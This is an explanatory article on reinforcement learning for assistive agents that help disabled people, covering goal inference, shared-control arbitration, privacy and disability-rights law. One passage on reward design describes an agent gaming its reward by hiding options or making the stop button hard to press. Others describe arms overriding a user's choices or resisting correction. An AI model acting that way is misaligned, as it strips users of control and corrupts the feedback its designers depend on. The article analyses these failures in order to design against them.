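# Reinforcement learning for AI agents that assist people with disabilities and preserve their agency

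## What does it mean to assist someone without undermining their agency?

Assistive technology means products and systems that help disabled people do what they want to do, from canes and screen readers to robot arms. Some of these systems now contain AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions. An agent in a robot arm can finish a reach that the user has begun. Other agents turn brain signals into cursor or limb movements (through a brain-computer interface), describe a room to a blind person, suggest words to someone who cannot speak, or operate a website by clicking and typing. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train these agents. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward that measures how good the outcome was, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. RL is human-centred when people's feedback, preferences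 or control shape the reward, the training or the evaluation.

A person with limited arm movement might use a joystick to steer a wheelchair-mounted robot arm toward a cup of water on a table that also holds a pill box. In *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies*, an essay first published in The Conversation, Elaine Short, a disabled roboticist at Tufts University, explains that this is hard because a joystick moves only front to back and side to side, while the arm can move in almost as many ways as a human arm. An agent can help by predicting what the person is about to do and moving the arm accordingly. Acting on a good prediction gets the person the water sooner and with less effort, but it also means the arm can bring the pills by mistake when the prediction is wrong.

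On 2 September 2026 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on access to assistive technology. Pakistan's delegate, introducing the text, said that around 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product, device or service, according to the UN's transcript of the *General Assembly* (2026). UN DESA (2025), the UN's economic and social department, reports that one person in three had such a need in 2021. These figures include eyeglasses and hearing aids, so they indicate little about demand for robot arms. ATscale's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on access to assistive technology* (2026), a press release from a partnership that campaigns on the issue, reports that fewer than 10% of those in need have access in low-income countries, against 90% in high-income ones.

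### Agency, the feeling of agency, and doing things alone

Agency here means a person's actual power to form their own aims, choose among options and affect what happens. Sense of agency means the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome, which researchers measure with questionnaires and timing judgements. A person can have either one without much of the other. Suppose a robotic arm moves to a cup just as the user pushes the joystick, but would have moved there whatever the user did. The user may feel in control while having almost no control. Now suppose the user has told the arm to bring water every hour and to stop on command. The arm moves without the joystick being used, so the user may feel little sense of causing each movement, but the user chose this arrangement and can end it.

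Independence, or doing things alone, is a separate concept, and much of the field has treated it as the goal. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found that researchers often wrote "autonomy" when they meant independence rather than the ability to act on one's own values. They trace this habit to rehabilitation engineering and to a 1988 US law that defined assistive technology by functional capabilities. Evaluations in that tradition measured completed tasks, errors and the time a user took to manage without help.

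Disabled activists had long used the word "independence" differently. Yildiz and Gerling (2026) recount in *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* that the Independent Living Movement of the mid-20th century described independence as the right to control one's life and to receive the support this takes. They also cite scholarship on a lasting disagreement, in which professionals tend to define independence as self-care and disabled people tend to define it as being in charge of decisions. A person who tells a human assistant "the cup, please, and leave the pills" is fully independent by the activists' definition, but by the professionals' definition is less independent than someone who spends ten minutes struggling with a joystick to get a sip of water. From here on, "independence" means doing things alone, and "agency" means control over decisions.

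People sometimes prefer less independence. Jang and colleagues mention wheelchair research in which some users found a device not worth the effort and preferred to have a carer do the task. They also describe the reverse case, in which a person has no choice but to rely on themselves and so gains independence but loses autonomy.

Interdependence, a term from disability studies and activism, starts from the observation that everyone relies on help. A power wheelchair user, for example, depends on paved roads, electricity and somebody to repair the chair. *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) brought the idea into assistive technology research. It drew attention to the work that disabled people themselves do to make things accessible, and offered interdependence as a complement to independence. Yildiz and Gerling report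 that some critics within the disability movement fear that talk of mutual reliance blurs the line between the help that non-disabled people exchange and the dependence that others impose on disabled people. In practice, care can be messy, with most of the power on one side.

Jang and colleagues respond to this by changing the question from "Can they do it?" to "Do they get to decide?" They use the term "relational sovereignty" for a disabled person's authority to choose when to act alone, when to accept help, and on what terms. On this view, dependence means living on terms that someone else has set, so a person alone with a machine can be as dependent as a person with a carer. The proposal comes from an interpretation of qualitative and theoretical papers, excluding purely algorithmic work, and it offers no method for determining whose terms a robot arm is following. It does provide a way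 to judge assistance that task completion does not, which is to ask whether the person could have had it done differently.

### Four ways to complete a task and take away a choice

Suppose a user pushes a joystick towards a cup at eight in the evening. The agent brings the pill box instead, because its records show that the user took pills at eight on many past evenings. The user takes the pills, and the task would be logged as a success. But perhaps the user meant to drink first, or had decided to skip a dose and ring the doctor. The agent has made the choice for the user, even if that choice was medically sensible.

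An agent can take a decision away from a user without contradicting anything the user has decided. Suppose the user nudges a robotic arm towards the middle of the table while still making up their mind, and the arm locks onto the cup. The first nudge has then settled a choice the user hadn't yet made. Short describes people doing something similar when they push a stranger's wheelchair without asking, which is why some users put spikes on the handles. The person pushing may well be heading for the right door, but they have still taken the decision away from the user.

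It is harder to notice when an assistant hides options, because the person can still choose freely among the rest. Short gives the example of a parent or friend who "helps" to clean and ends up hiding everything you need. A robotic arm does the same if it tidies the table after lunch and puts the pill box in a drawer. So does a screen that lists only the objects the agent expects its user to want.

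Agency also depends on how hard it is to refuse help. If the robotic arm stops only when the user holds down a small button for three seconds, and resumes after a pause, stopping it may be the hardest action of the day for a person with limited arm movement. Drinking whatever arrives is easier. A designer who reads the absence of objections as consent will conclude that the user is content, when the user may simply have found it too hard to object.

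Short contrasts this kind of help with the disability community's own model, in which assistance is a joint effort and the person who receives it stays in control. Earlier researchers working on assisted robot arms assumed that people would ignore the machine's contribution. Short's lab found that people soon noticed it, tried to work out what it was doing, and then tried to get it to do what they wanted. The essay gives no numbers and does not describe the participants, so readers cannot tell from it how much collaboration helps. The finding still matters for design, because a push on the joystick may be an attempt to correct the agent as well as a sign of where the robot's hand should go. In the project summarized in *Mutually Assistive Robotics* (2022), Short, Sinapov and colleagues set out to give users control over both the goal of a task and how the robot moves. For example, a user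 may want the robot to bring a cup slowly, from the left, with the handle towards them.

### The basis in rights

These concerns have a basis in international law. The first principle in Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* is respect for dignity, individual autonomy "including the freedom to make one's own choices", and independence. Article 12 requires states to give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise their legal capacity, with safeguards that respect their rights, will and preferences.

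The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets Article 12 of its convention in *General comment No. 1* (2014), which distinguishes substitute from supported decision-making. In substitute decision-making, such as guardianship, the law removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for one decision, and someone the person may not have chosen decides based on the person's supposed best interests. In supported decision-making, helpers may explain, interpret or communicate, but the person's own will and preferences govern. If nobody can establish these after significant efforts, the committee calls for the best interpretation of them and rules out a judgement of best interests. It also insists on the right to take risks and make mistakes, and to refuse support or end it at any time. The arm that brings pills because they are due follows substitute decision-making, and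 the three-second stop button does not satisfy the right to refuse support.

This carries over only partly, because Article 12 concerns decisions with legal effect, such as signing a contract or consenting to treatment, and picking up a cup doesn't require legal capacity. It bears more directly on the pill box and on a computer-use agent that moves its user's money. For daily life, the better authority is *General comment No. 5* (2017), on the right to live independently, from the same UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The committee holds that independent living means choice and control and should not be reduced to carrying out daily activities by oneself. Its examples include everyday choices such as what to eat, whether to sleep late and whether to have candles on the table. Both comments address states, so a manufacturer who wants a specification for a robot arm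 has to work it out by analogy.

### Reinforcement learning and the hidden goal

RL describes the arm's situation in a few standard terms. The state, s, is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: the position of the arm, whether the gripper is open, where the cup and the pill box stand. An action, a, is something the agent can do, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. After each action the state changes, with probabilities that engineers write as T(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. The agent also receives a reward, r. Training adjusts the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, so as to raise the expected value of the total

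G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

If the agent could observe the whole state, this would be a Markov decision process, the basic model of RL. But the assisting arm cannot observe the user's goal, g, which is either the cup or the pill box. The goal is part of the state because it determines both what the person will do next and which outcome deserves a reward. The agent's cameras show the table and its joystick reading shows a push to the left, but neither shows g. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the basic model a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has to act on a belief, a probability for each possible goal, which it revises as the person moves.

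Even this model makes assumptions about the user. In its simplest form, the goal g exists from the start and stays fixed, but agency includes being able to form a goal and to abandon it partway through a task. The list of goals may also be incomplete. As Short mentions, people can take a robot trained to carry a cup of water and use it to water their plants. An agent whose list contains only "cup" and "pill box" would treat the tilt of the cup as an error and correct it.

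How the agent acts on its belief about the person's goal depends on the reward, and an example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose that the arm alone delivers an object in 5 seconds and that the person, steering all the way, needs 15. The agent's initial best guess about the goal is right 80% of the time, and after the person steers for 2 seconds, the goal is certain. Each second subtracts 1 point, and γ is 1. The first reward gives 20 points for delivering either object. The second gives 20 points only for delivering the object the person wanted. The third adds to the second a bonus of 1 point for each second the person steers.

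| What the arm does | Either object | Wanted object | Wanted object, with steering bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once on its best guess | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Lets the person steer for 2 seconds, then finishes | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Lets the person steer all the way | 5 | 5 | 20 |

If the reward depends only on completing a task, the agent earns the most by taking over at once, whether or not it has guessed correctly what the user wants. If the pill box were one second nearer, fetching it would earn 16, even when the user clearly wanted a drink.

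If the agent is rewarded only for the wanted object, it waits in this example, but only because it is unsure what the user wants. If its first guess is right with probability p, acting at once earns an average reward of 20p − 5, which exceeds the 13 it gets by waiting when p is above 0.9. An agent that has learnt its user's habits well will set off before the user has touched the joystick. Better prediction makes this problem worse, because the reward gives no value to the user making the decision.

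This repair also assumes that somebody can check what the person wanted. Designers cannot observe g any more than the agent can, so they may be tempted to count a delivery as correct if the user accepts it. An agent could then raise its score by putting a pill box in a drawer or making a stop button hard to press, because a user with fewer alternatives, or with no easy way to object, accepts more of what arrives. An agent can learn this behaviour only if it is capable of it and happens to try it during training, but the reward would not discourage it.

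The steering bonus causes the opposite problem, because the arm now gets the most reward by never helping. That may suit a user who likes to steer, but it fails to help one who is tired and would rather hand over control after the first push. The bonus rewards independence, but the user needs a say in how much independence to have. This preference varies between people and over the course of a day, and the agent cannot observe it directly. A designer can add it to the hidden part of the state alongside g, but the agent must then infer both from one joystick.

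## How does an agent infer what a person wants?

Goal inference means estimating what a person is trying to do from their behaviour and surroundings. The agent controlling the robot arm can draw on the user's hand and eye movements, muscle and brain activity, and voice, as well as a camera's view of the table. These signals vary with the user's goal, but also with tiredness, tremor, lighting and who else is in the room.

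### What the signals reveal and how they fail

A push on a joystick is deliberate, which makes it good evidence, but it gives only a direction, and the cup and the pill box may lie in nearly the same one. The joystick also has fewer axes than the arm, so Xiao and Cossovich (2026) explain in *VoiceGuard* that picking up a cup takes separate control modes for moving the gripper, turning the wrist and grasping. The same push has a different effect in each mode. Some people cannot steer continuously. Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* that people with severe motor impairments can often give only left and right commands with the head, or on and off commands through a single switch.

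Eye gaze needs no hand movement and often precedes action. Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent at a Glance* that looking at a bottle's cap suggests a different intention from looking at its body. But gaze indicates a point, not how to turn the gripper, and people look at many things they don't want. A user might look at a pill box only to make sure a robot arm won't knock it over. GAMMA, the system Tay and colleagues built, therefore ignores a look unless it stays within a small area for two seconds. When they recorded six students looking naturally at a task, this rule worked for five. The sixth also kept looking at the robot, probably to monitor it.

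Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes twelve days in the home of a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia, who controlled a mobile robot with hand gestures detected by EMG. The software recognised gestures with a precision of 90.9% for his left hand but only 76.6% for his right, so the researchers cut the right-hand set from five gestures to three. Accuracy also changed from day to day, partly with his condition. The study had only one participant, but studies of disabled users in their own homes are rare in this literature.

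An agent can use brain activity to infer what people want when they cannot use their hands or speak. Electroencephalography (EEG) records this activity through the scalp, where other electrical activity easily drowns it out, and Rabiee and colleagues say that users often need long training. Implanted electrodes give richer signals, but they require surgery and recalibration, and the signals may not last. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) combines EEG with augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the user's view of the room, for people who are severely paralysed and cannot speak.

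A user can state the goal directly in speech, but this fails when the words are ambiguous, when the microphone picks up a carer talking to someone else, or when the software cannot understand the user's voice. In VoiceGuard, a language model turns each spoken request into a short form with fields such as target and destination, and a separate rule-based program checks the form before the arm moves. "Bring that" leaves the target unclear, so the system asks the user to name the object. A remark addressed to a carer should produce no form. The system handled 55 of 60 utterances correctly, but the first author spoke all of them, so the test did not measure how well the system handles impaired speech.

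When an agent misreads a gesture, the equipment may be at fault. Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans* that their robot missed or misread 13.6% of pointing gestures. The same recognition software got 28.9% wrong in an earlier study, and they attribute the improvement to better camera calibration.

### From signals to a probability

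Bayes' rule combines such evidence into one estimate. For a goal g and an observed signal x,

P(g | x) = P(x | g) P(g) / Σ P(x | g′) P(g′)

where the sum runs over all the goals on the agent's list. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the signal arrives. P(x | g) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would produce that signal. The result, P(g | x), is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next signal.

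Suppose the cup and the pill box start at 50% each. In the agent's model of the user, a push to the left has probability 0.7 if the goal is the cup and 0.4 if it is the pill box. After two such pushes, the probability of the cup is

0.5 × 0.7² / (0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.4²) = 0.245 / 0.325 ≈ 75%.

Now suppose the user has a tremor, and the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The same two pushes should then give 0.5 × 0.55² / (0.5 × 0.55² + 0.5 × 0.45²), or about 60%. The agent applied the rule correctly but used the wrong model of the person. The gap between the two estimates widens over the first few pushes.

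| Pushes to the left | Agent's estimate for the cup | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 55% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 65% |
| 7 | 98% | 80% |

If the arm starts moving once its estimate passes 80%, it does so after three pushes and goes towards the wrong object about a third of the time. With the correct model, it would wait for seven pushes.

The agent adds another signal by multiplying in its likelihood. If a user is twice as likely to look at the cup when they want it as when they don't, a look at the cup raises the agent's 75% to 86%. This multiplication assumes that the signals are independent for a given goal, but often they are not. One muscle spasm can produce four pushes in a row, which the agent would count as four separate pieces of evidence. The user's eyes may also follow the arm as it moves toward the cup, and the agent would then count a look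 caused by its own guess as evidence for that guess.

The prior also matters because it reflects the user's habits. If the user takes pills on most evenings, the agent may start with a 90% probability that they want the pill box. Two pushes to the left then raise the cup's probability only to 25%, and the cup doesn't become the more likely goal until the fourth push. A prior like this saves effort on ordinary evenings, but a user who wants something different has to push more times to get it, which is a burden for someone who finds movement tiring.

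One way to handle tremor is to tell the agent how noisy the user's hand movements are. *Assistron*, by Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), does something close to this. It treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the user intends, and combines it with the movement that a pre-trained robot model predicts. The designer sets the noise level, and a higher level makes the final movement follow the model's prediction more closely. Describing an unsteady hand accurately therefore makes the agent less overconfident about what each push means, but it also gives the user less control over the robot arm. Better evidence of what the user wants avoids this trade-off, and it can come from a steadier signal, from measuring what the user can physically do, or from asking them.

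### An RL agent with Bayes' rule inside it

Rabiee and colleagues built this kind of inference into an RL agent called ARAS. The user has three inputs (left, right and nothing), but the arm has seven actions, including moving forward, grasping and releasing, so the agent has to choose the actions the user cannot command. At each moment, it scores every mug or bin in view by how consistent the last four steps of input and movement are with that object being the user's goal. If no goal reaches 80% probability, the agent treats the goal as unknown and either follows the user's input or holds still. Otherwise it acts on the most likely goal. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on the probabilities being accurate, as the tremor example shows.

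The reward has three parts: one for closeness to the inferred goal, one for choosing the same action as the user's input, and one for finishing the task, with a penalty for failure. The first part rewards the agent for approaching the object it infers the user wants, even if that inference is wrong.

The researchers trained ARAS on 50,000 simulated episodes with synthetic users. They assumed that the users' inputs matched their intentions, which sometimes changed midway through an episode. In simulated tests where the user switched both mug and bin during the task, ARAS succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 69.4% for an earlier method that assumes a fixed goal. This is an advance, at least in simulation, because people do change their minds partway through a task.

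They then tested ARAS on a physical arm with 23 healthy participants, who used a keyboard. Participants completed 92.9% of tasks with ARAS and 86.5% when they controlled every action themselves, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). ARAS did significantly reduce the time taken and the number of key presses. It is hard to predict from these results how well ARAS would work for the people it is meant to help. Someone who can only signal left and right could not have used the manual mode, so ARAS might help them far more than it helped these participants. But their signals might also not fit its model of the user. Researchers at the University of Rhode Island plan to test their project HERO, which also uses RL to amplify impaired input, with people with paralysis as well as healthy participants.

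### Learning what a person's signals mean

Bayesian inference requires someone to specify how a person behaves when they want the cup. An interface can instead learn this from the person's own use of it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind, ASHA, in which people moved a simulated wheelchair-mounted arm with their eyes. Their only feedback was a button press at the end of each attempt to mark success or failure. Learning both to control seven joints and to interpret someone's gaze from one button press about every 13 seconds would normally take many hours. ASHA avoids this by learning to move the arm before the user starts.

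In the first phase, called offline pre-training, the arm practises by RL in simulation with no person involved. It learns to press five light switches and to reach two bottles behind a sliding door, using rewards that the researchers wrote for each task. One neural network, the encoder, compresses the description of a task (here, the target's position) into three numbers. Another, the policy, takes those numbers and the current state of the scene and produces a torque for each of the arm's seven joints. Training penalises the encoder for passing on more detail than the task needs. The three numbers are coordinates in a latent space, where each point stands for a behaviour, such as reaching for the left-hand bottle.

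In the second phase the user joins in. Eye-tracking software turns each webcam image into 128 numbers, and a new network learns to map these gaze features to a point in the latent space. The policy from the first phase then turns that point into joint torques. The new network therefore only has to output three numbers, and the arm moves coherently from the start, though often towards the wrong object.

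ASHA also learns more from each button press than whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose the user looks at the cup, but the arm goes to the pill box and the user presses "failure". This happens twice, and on the third attempt the arm reaches the cup and the user presses "success". The system now assumes that the user wanted the cup all three times, so the two failed attempts also become examples of what this user's eyes do when they want the cup. It uses the pre-trained policy to work out which torques would have been right at every moment of each attempt, and adjusts the gaze network to reduce the squared difference between those torques and the ones it produced.

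Twelve people with an average age of 21 took part, and the paper reports no disabilities among them. The researchers compared ASHA with an interface that learnt once, from participants' gaze as they watched videos of the arm, and then stayed fixed. The two performed equally well at first, but ASHA did better after about 20 attempts. Over 50 attempts, or about 11 minutes, most participants had a higher success rate with ASHA, and they reported feeling more in control. The researchers also used simulated users to test which parts of the method mattered. On the light switches, the full method succeeded 83% of the time. The success rate fell to 54% without the relabelling of failures and to zero without pre-training.

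Participants used their eyes quite differently. One stared at the target throughout, while another looked as far left or right as possible until the arm reached it. ASHA could learn either habit, whereas a designer who assumed that people look at what they want would have misread the second participant.

The method depends on people repeating the same request until it works. If a user gave up on the cup and settled for the pill box, ASHA would wrongly learn that their earlier looks at the cup had meant the pill box. In the study, participants moved on after five failed attempts, and the system learnt nothing from those attempts because it had no success to compare them with. Across all the methods and conditions tested, participants reached this limit in 20% of the switch tasks and 6% of the bottle tasks. The people whose signals are hardest to interpret would therefore provide the fewest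 usable examples.

### Inferring a goal through conversation

Sometimes the object a user wants is out of the robot's sight, such as a cup in a cupboard. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues trained an interaction manager, the part of a robot that chooses what to say or do next, for a task in which a person and a robot look for an object together. The person can speak or point. The robot can ask a question, point, open a drawer or show what it has found. It tracks what type of object the person wants, where it might be, and which particular object it is. For each of these, the state records whether the robot's information is missing, matches the person's, or is mistaken.

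RL needs thousands of practice conversations, so the researchers built a simulated user from recordings of older adults working with nursing students. People in the recordings rarely misunderstood each other, so to give the robot more practice at recovering from mistakes, the researchers added synthetic misunderstandings and corrupted a quarter of the cases in which the robot had understood correctly. The robot briefly imitated the recordings, then learnt by trial and error. It lost 1 point for each move, gained 2 for success, and lost 50 for checking a detail that the user had not yet mentioned.

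Twelve healthy adults then worked with a physical robot for 75 trials, and it found the object in 96% of them. An earlier version with hand-written rules had found it in 85.7%, but with different people and weaker speech recognition. When the researchers ran the old system on the new recordings, 10.2% of its replies made no sense, compared with 9.8% for the new one. RL's main benefit here was that nobody had to write the rules by hand.

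The breakdown of errors is more useful than the success rate. Of the 46 replies that made no sense to the person, only 7 came from the learnt policy acting on correct input. Most of the others followed mistakes in recognising speech, identifying the type of statement, or locating where the person was pointing. The speakers were all healthy, and a user's slurred speech or limited reach would make these mistakes more likely.

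### Vision-language models

All these systems choose among goals or tasks that a designer has prepared. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can describe a goal nobody listed. GAMMA marks where the user looked on a camera image and uses such a model to infer what they want done. The best model tested picked the right option from those provided in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes and 73% of 45 more varied ones. *IntenBot* (2026) uses a language model to interpret imprecise speech, gaze and pointing together, so its designers don't have to specify a likelihood for every combination.

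An agent can also infer what a user wants from video of the robot arm as the user steers it. *CASPER* (2025) infers intent from short stretches of steering and picks a matching skill from a library. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, go further with a model called VIM, which describes both the current action ("pick up the apple") and its purpose ("put the apple on the plate"). They trained VIM on recordings of 5,500 robot demonstrations and tested it on another 550, scoring how close its descriptions were in meaning to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. VIM scored 0.82 for the purpose, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.55. In trials on a real arm, the operator confirmed VIM's description before the robot took over, and spent about 40% less time steering than with GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper does not mention any disabled operators.

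VIM scored 0.78 from the first image of an action, before the operator had made the movement, and reached only 0.85 near the end. Some of that early score may come from the gripper's starting position and the list of completed actions that VIM also receives. But most of its success seems to come from a strong prior about what people usually do in a similar scene. That prior works well when someone wants to put fruit on a plate, but less well when they want to water a plant from a drinking cup. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that VIM doesn't provide a calibrated probability of being right. An agent that relies on it therefore has no sound basis for an 80% threshold, so the operator's confirmation is an essential part of the design.

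### The privacy cost of sensing

Using more signals usually improves the estimate but requires more recording. ASHA films the user's face and eyes for as long as it runs, and its training memory never discards old data. GAMMA's users wear Meta's Project Aria glasses, whose camera records whatever is in front of the wearer, including other people. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues sent participants' speech to a Google cloud service and planned to add the study data to a public collection. Their participants had given informed consent, but a carer or visitor who talks near a microphone in someone's home usually has not consented to being recorded.

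Gaze is especially revealing because people have much less control over where they look than over what they say. The agent's inferences can also be sensitive. An agent that predicts its user will want the pill box at eight each evening effectively has a record of when they take medicine, and if the prediction is wrong several evenings in a row, that might show they have stopped.

Some of this exposure is avoidable. VoiceGuard listens for a wake phrase on the user's own device and sends audio to a cloud model only after hearing it. The device also handles the command "stop", so the user can halt the arm without a network connection. The system still logs a transcript of each request so that someone can check its decisions later, and the wake phrase does not help people who cannot say it. Keeping video at home need not make the help slower. VIM runs on a consumer graphics card and took 0.7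 to 0.8 seconds per prediction, while the cloud models in the same trials took 1.9 to 3.5 seconds.

Designers can also measure what each sensor contributes. When Jia and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, VIM's score for the purpose fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. A user who knew that a camera made so little difference could reasonably switch it off.

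## How do person and machine share control?

Even when an agent has estimated the user's goal, the movement it computes for a robot arm may point in a different direction from the user's joystick command. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much each contributes at a given moment. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of it. The shares can stay fixed, or control can pass back and forth at set points, so that the person steers to the table and the agent does the grasping. Both can act in parallel, with the user positioning the gripper while the agent turns it. Or the system can continuously blend the two commands into one.

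### Blending two commands

The usual formula for blending is a weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the machine's share. Suppose the cup is to the right of the gripper and the pill box is straight ahead. The user pushes right at full speed, which is the command (1, 0). The agent has inferred that the user wants the pill box, so its command is (0, 1).

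With α = 0.5, the output is 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5).

With α = 0.75, it is 0.75 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 0) = (0.25, 0.75).

In the first case, the arm moves diagonally, between the two objects and towards neither. In the second, it moves mostly towards the pill box, 18 degrees from the agent's direction and 72 degrees from the user's.

If the user notices and pulls straight back, the command becomes (0, −1), and the arm's forward speed is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. At α = 0.5 the arm stands still. At α = 0.75 the user's 25% share is too small to reverse the arm, which continues towards the pill box at half speed however hard the user pulls.

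Averaging can also fail when both commands are sensible. If a jug stands in front of the gripper, the user might steer around it to the right, (1, 1), and the agent to the left, (−1, 1). The average is (0, 1), which sends the gripper straight into the jug. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a basic weakness of linear blending.

### When confidence sets the balance

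Many systems raise α, written here as the robot's share of control, as the agent becomes more confident about the goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), α stays at 0.4 until confidence passes 0.6, then rises with confidence and with closeness to the object. Right beside the object, α equals confidence minus 0.2, so it reaches 0.8 when the agent is certain.

This works well if the confidence is accurate. In the earlier example of a user with a tremor, the agent was 84% sure of the cup after three pushes to the left, when the correct figure was 65%. Close to the objects, the rule would set α at 0.64 instead of 0.45. About a third of the time, this user wants the pill box and so pushes right, directly against the arm's movement. With α at 0.45, the arm turns round at once, though slowly, but at 0.64 it continues towards the cup at 28% of full speed.

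The opposing push is also evidence about the goal, so the agent's confidence falls. If every push is either left or right, each push to the right halves the agent's estimate of the odds that the user wants the cup. Its confidence drops from 84% to 73% and then to 57%, and the arm changes direction only after the second push. By then the gripper may have reached the cup, because this rule gives the user the least control where there is the least room to correct a mistake.

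### When disagreement sets the balance

An arbitration rule can instead respond to the conflict itself. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, set α from the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

α is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at a right angle, and 0.002 when they point in opposite directions, which gives the user almost full control. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the user's goal.

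In SAPS, a vision-language-action model generates the robot's arm commands from camera images and a written instruction. Zhou and colleagues compared their rule with a fixed half share and with "takeover", in which any push on the joystick sets α to 0. In all three, the robot has full control when the user isn't steering. Fourteen non-disabled people did the tasks in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm.

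| Control | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed half share | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Share set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

A robot that almost always failed alone still helped people when they could correct it. A fixed, equal split of control did not help in simulation, probably because one task required people to push steadily against the robot's movement. Direct control was unusually hard in this study because participants watched the real arm through a webcam and had 50 seconds to finish.

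Zhou and colleagues also worked with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders. On the real arm, assistance cut his task time by 15.5% without changing his success rate, but he still ranked direct control first. His extensive experience with robot arms may partly explain this. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, assistance saved the participant the most time when he drove the robot between rooms and lined it up with distant objects. For objects he could see well, steering the robot himself was sometimes as quick.

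Disagreement is an ambiguous signal, however, because a muscle spasm and a change of mind can produce the same push. Song and colleagues point out that no threshold on the size of the disagreement can tell them apart. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for teaching robots rather than assisting disabled people, also gives the operator more control when they push harder, but a user with limited strength may be unable to push harder.

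Some rules combine confidence and disagreement. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), the robot's share of control rises with confidence in the inferred goal and in the robot's ability to carry it out, and falls when the user's and robot's commands disagree. But disagreement has a limited effect. If confidence alone would give the robot a share of 0.9, complete opposition from the user lowers it only to 0.77, so the arm still moves in the direction the robot commands.

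### Planning for several goals at once

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that an agent hardly helps if it avoids wrong guesses by waiting until it is nearly certain of the user's goal, because it may not be certain until the user has almost reached that goal. The agent can help sooner when a movement is useful whichever goal is right. If the cup and the pill box are both on the far side of the table, moving the arm across the table helps with either.

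*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) turned this idea into a method. It treats the hidden goal as part of a POMDP, but solving that exactly takes too much computation. The approximation works out, for each possible goal, what it would cost to take an action now and then finish in the best way. It weights those costs by the probability of each goal, and the agent takes the action with the lowest total:

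choose the action a that minimises Σ P(g) × cost(s, a, g)

Suppose that turning towards the cup leaves 5 seconds of work if the user wants the cup and 8 if they want the pill box, and that turning towards the pill box does the reverse. Moving straight ahead leaves 6 seconds either way. If the two goals are equally likely, turning leaves an average of 6.5 seconds, so the agent moves straight ahead. It turns towards the cup once the cup's probability passes two thirds, when an agent that waited for 80% certainty would still be doing nothing. In the tests by Javdani and colleagues, people reached their goals faster and with less input using this kind of agent than using one that predicted the goal first and then acted.

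The name comes from a shortcut in the calculation, which assumes that the goal becomes known immediately after the next action. Under that assumption, finding out what the user wants has no value, so the agent never pauses or asks a question just to learn the goal. The method also needs a list of goals, the cost of reaching each one, and models of how the user behaves and how the arm's actions change the scene.

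Song and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with their own system, RT-V2, which assigns probabilities to several candidate routes, such as passing left or right of a jug. It combines these probabilities with the user's command, allowing for noise in the input device, and chooses the most probable movement that avoids a collision. Because it picks one route instead of averaging them, it can follow the user's commands around the jug.

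The researchers first trained RT-V2 to imitate 900,000 routes from a planning program, then used RL on imagined continuations of those routes. RT-V2 earned 1 point for reaching any goal and lost 1 for hitting an obstacle. When it drove alone in simulation, RL helped raise its success rate from 28% to 93%, and a hard limit on collisions raised it to 100%. The reward is the same for reaching the cup or the pill box, so only the user's later commands can show which one they want.

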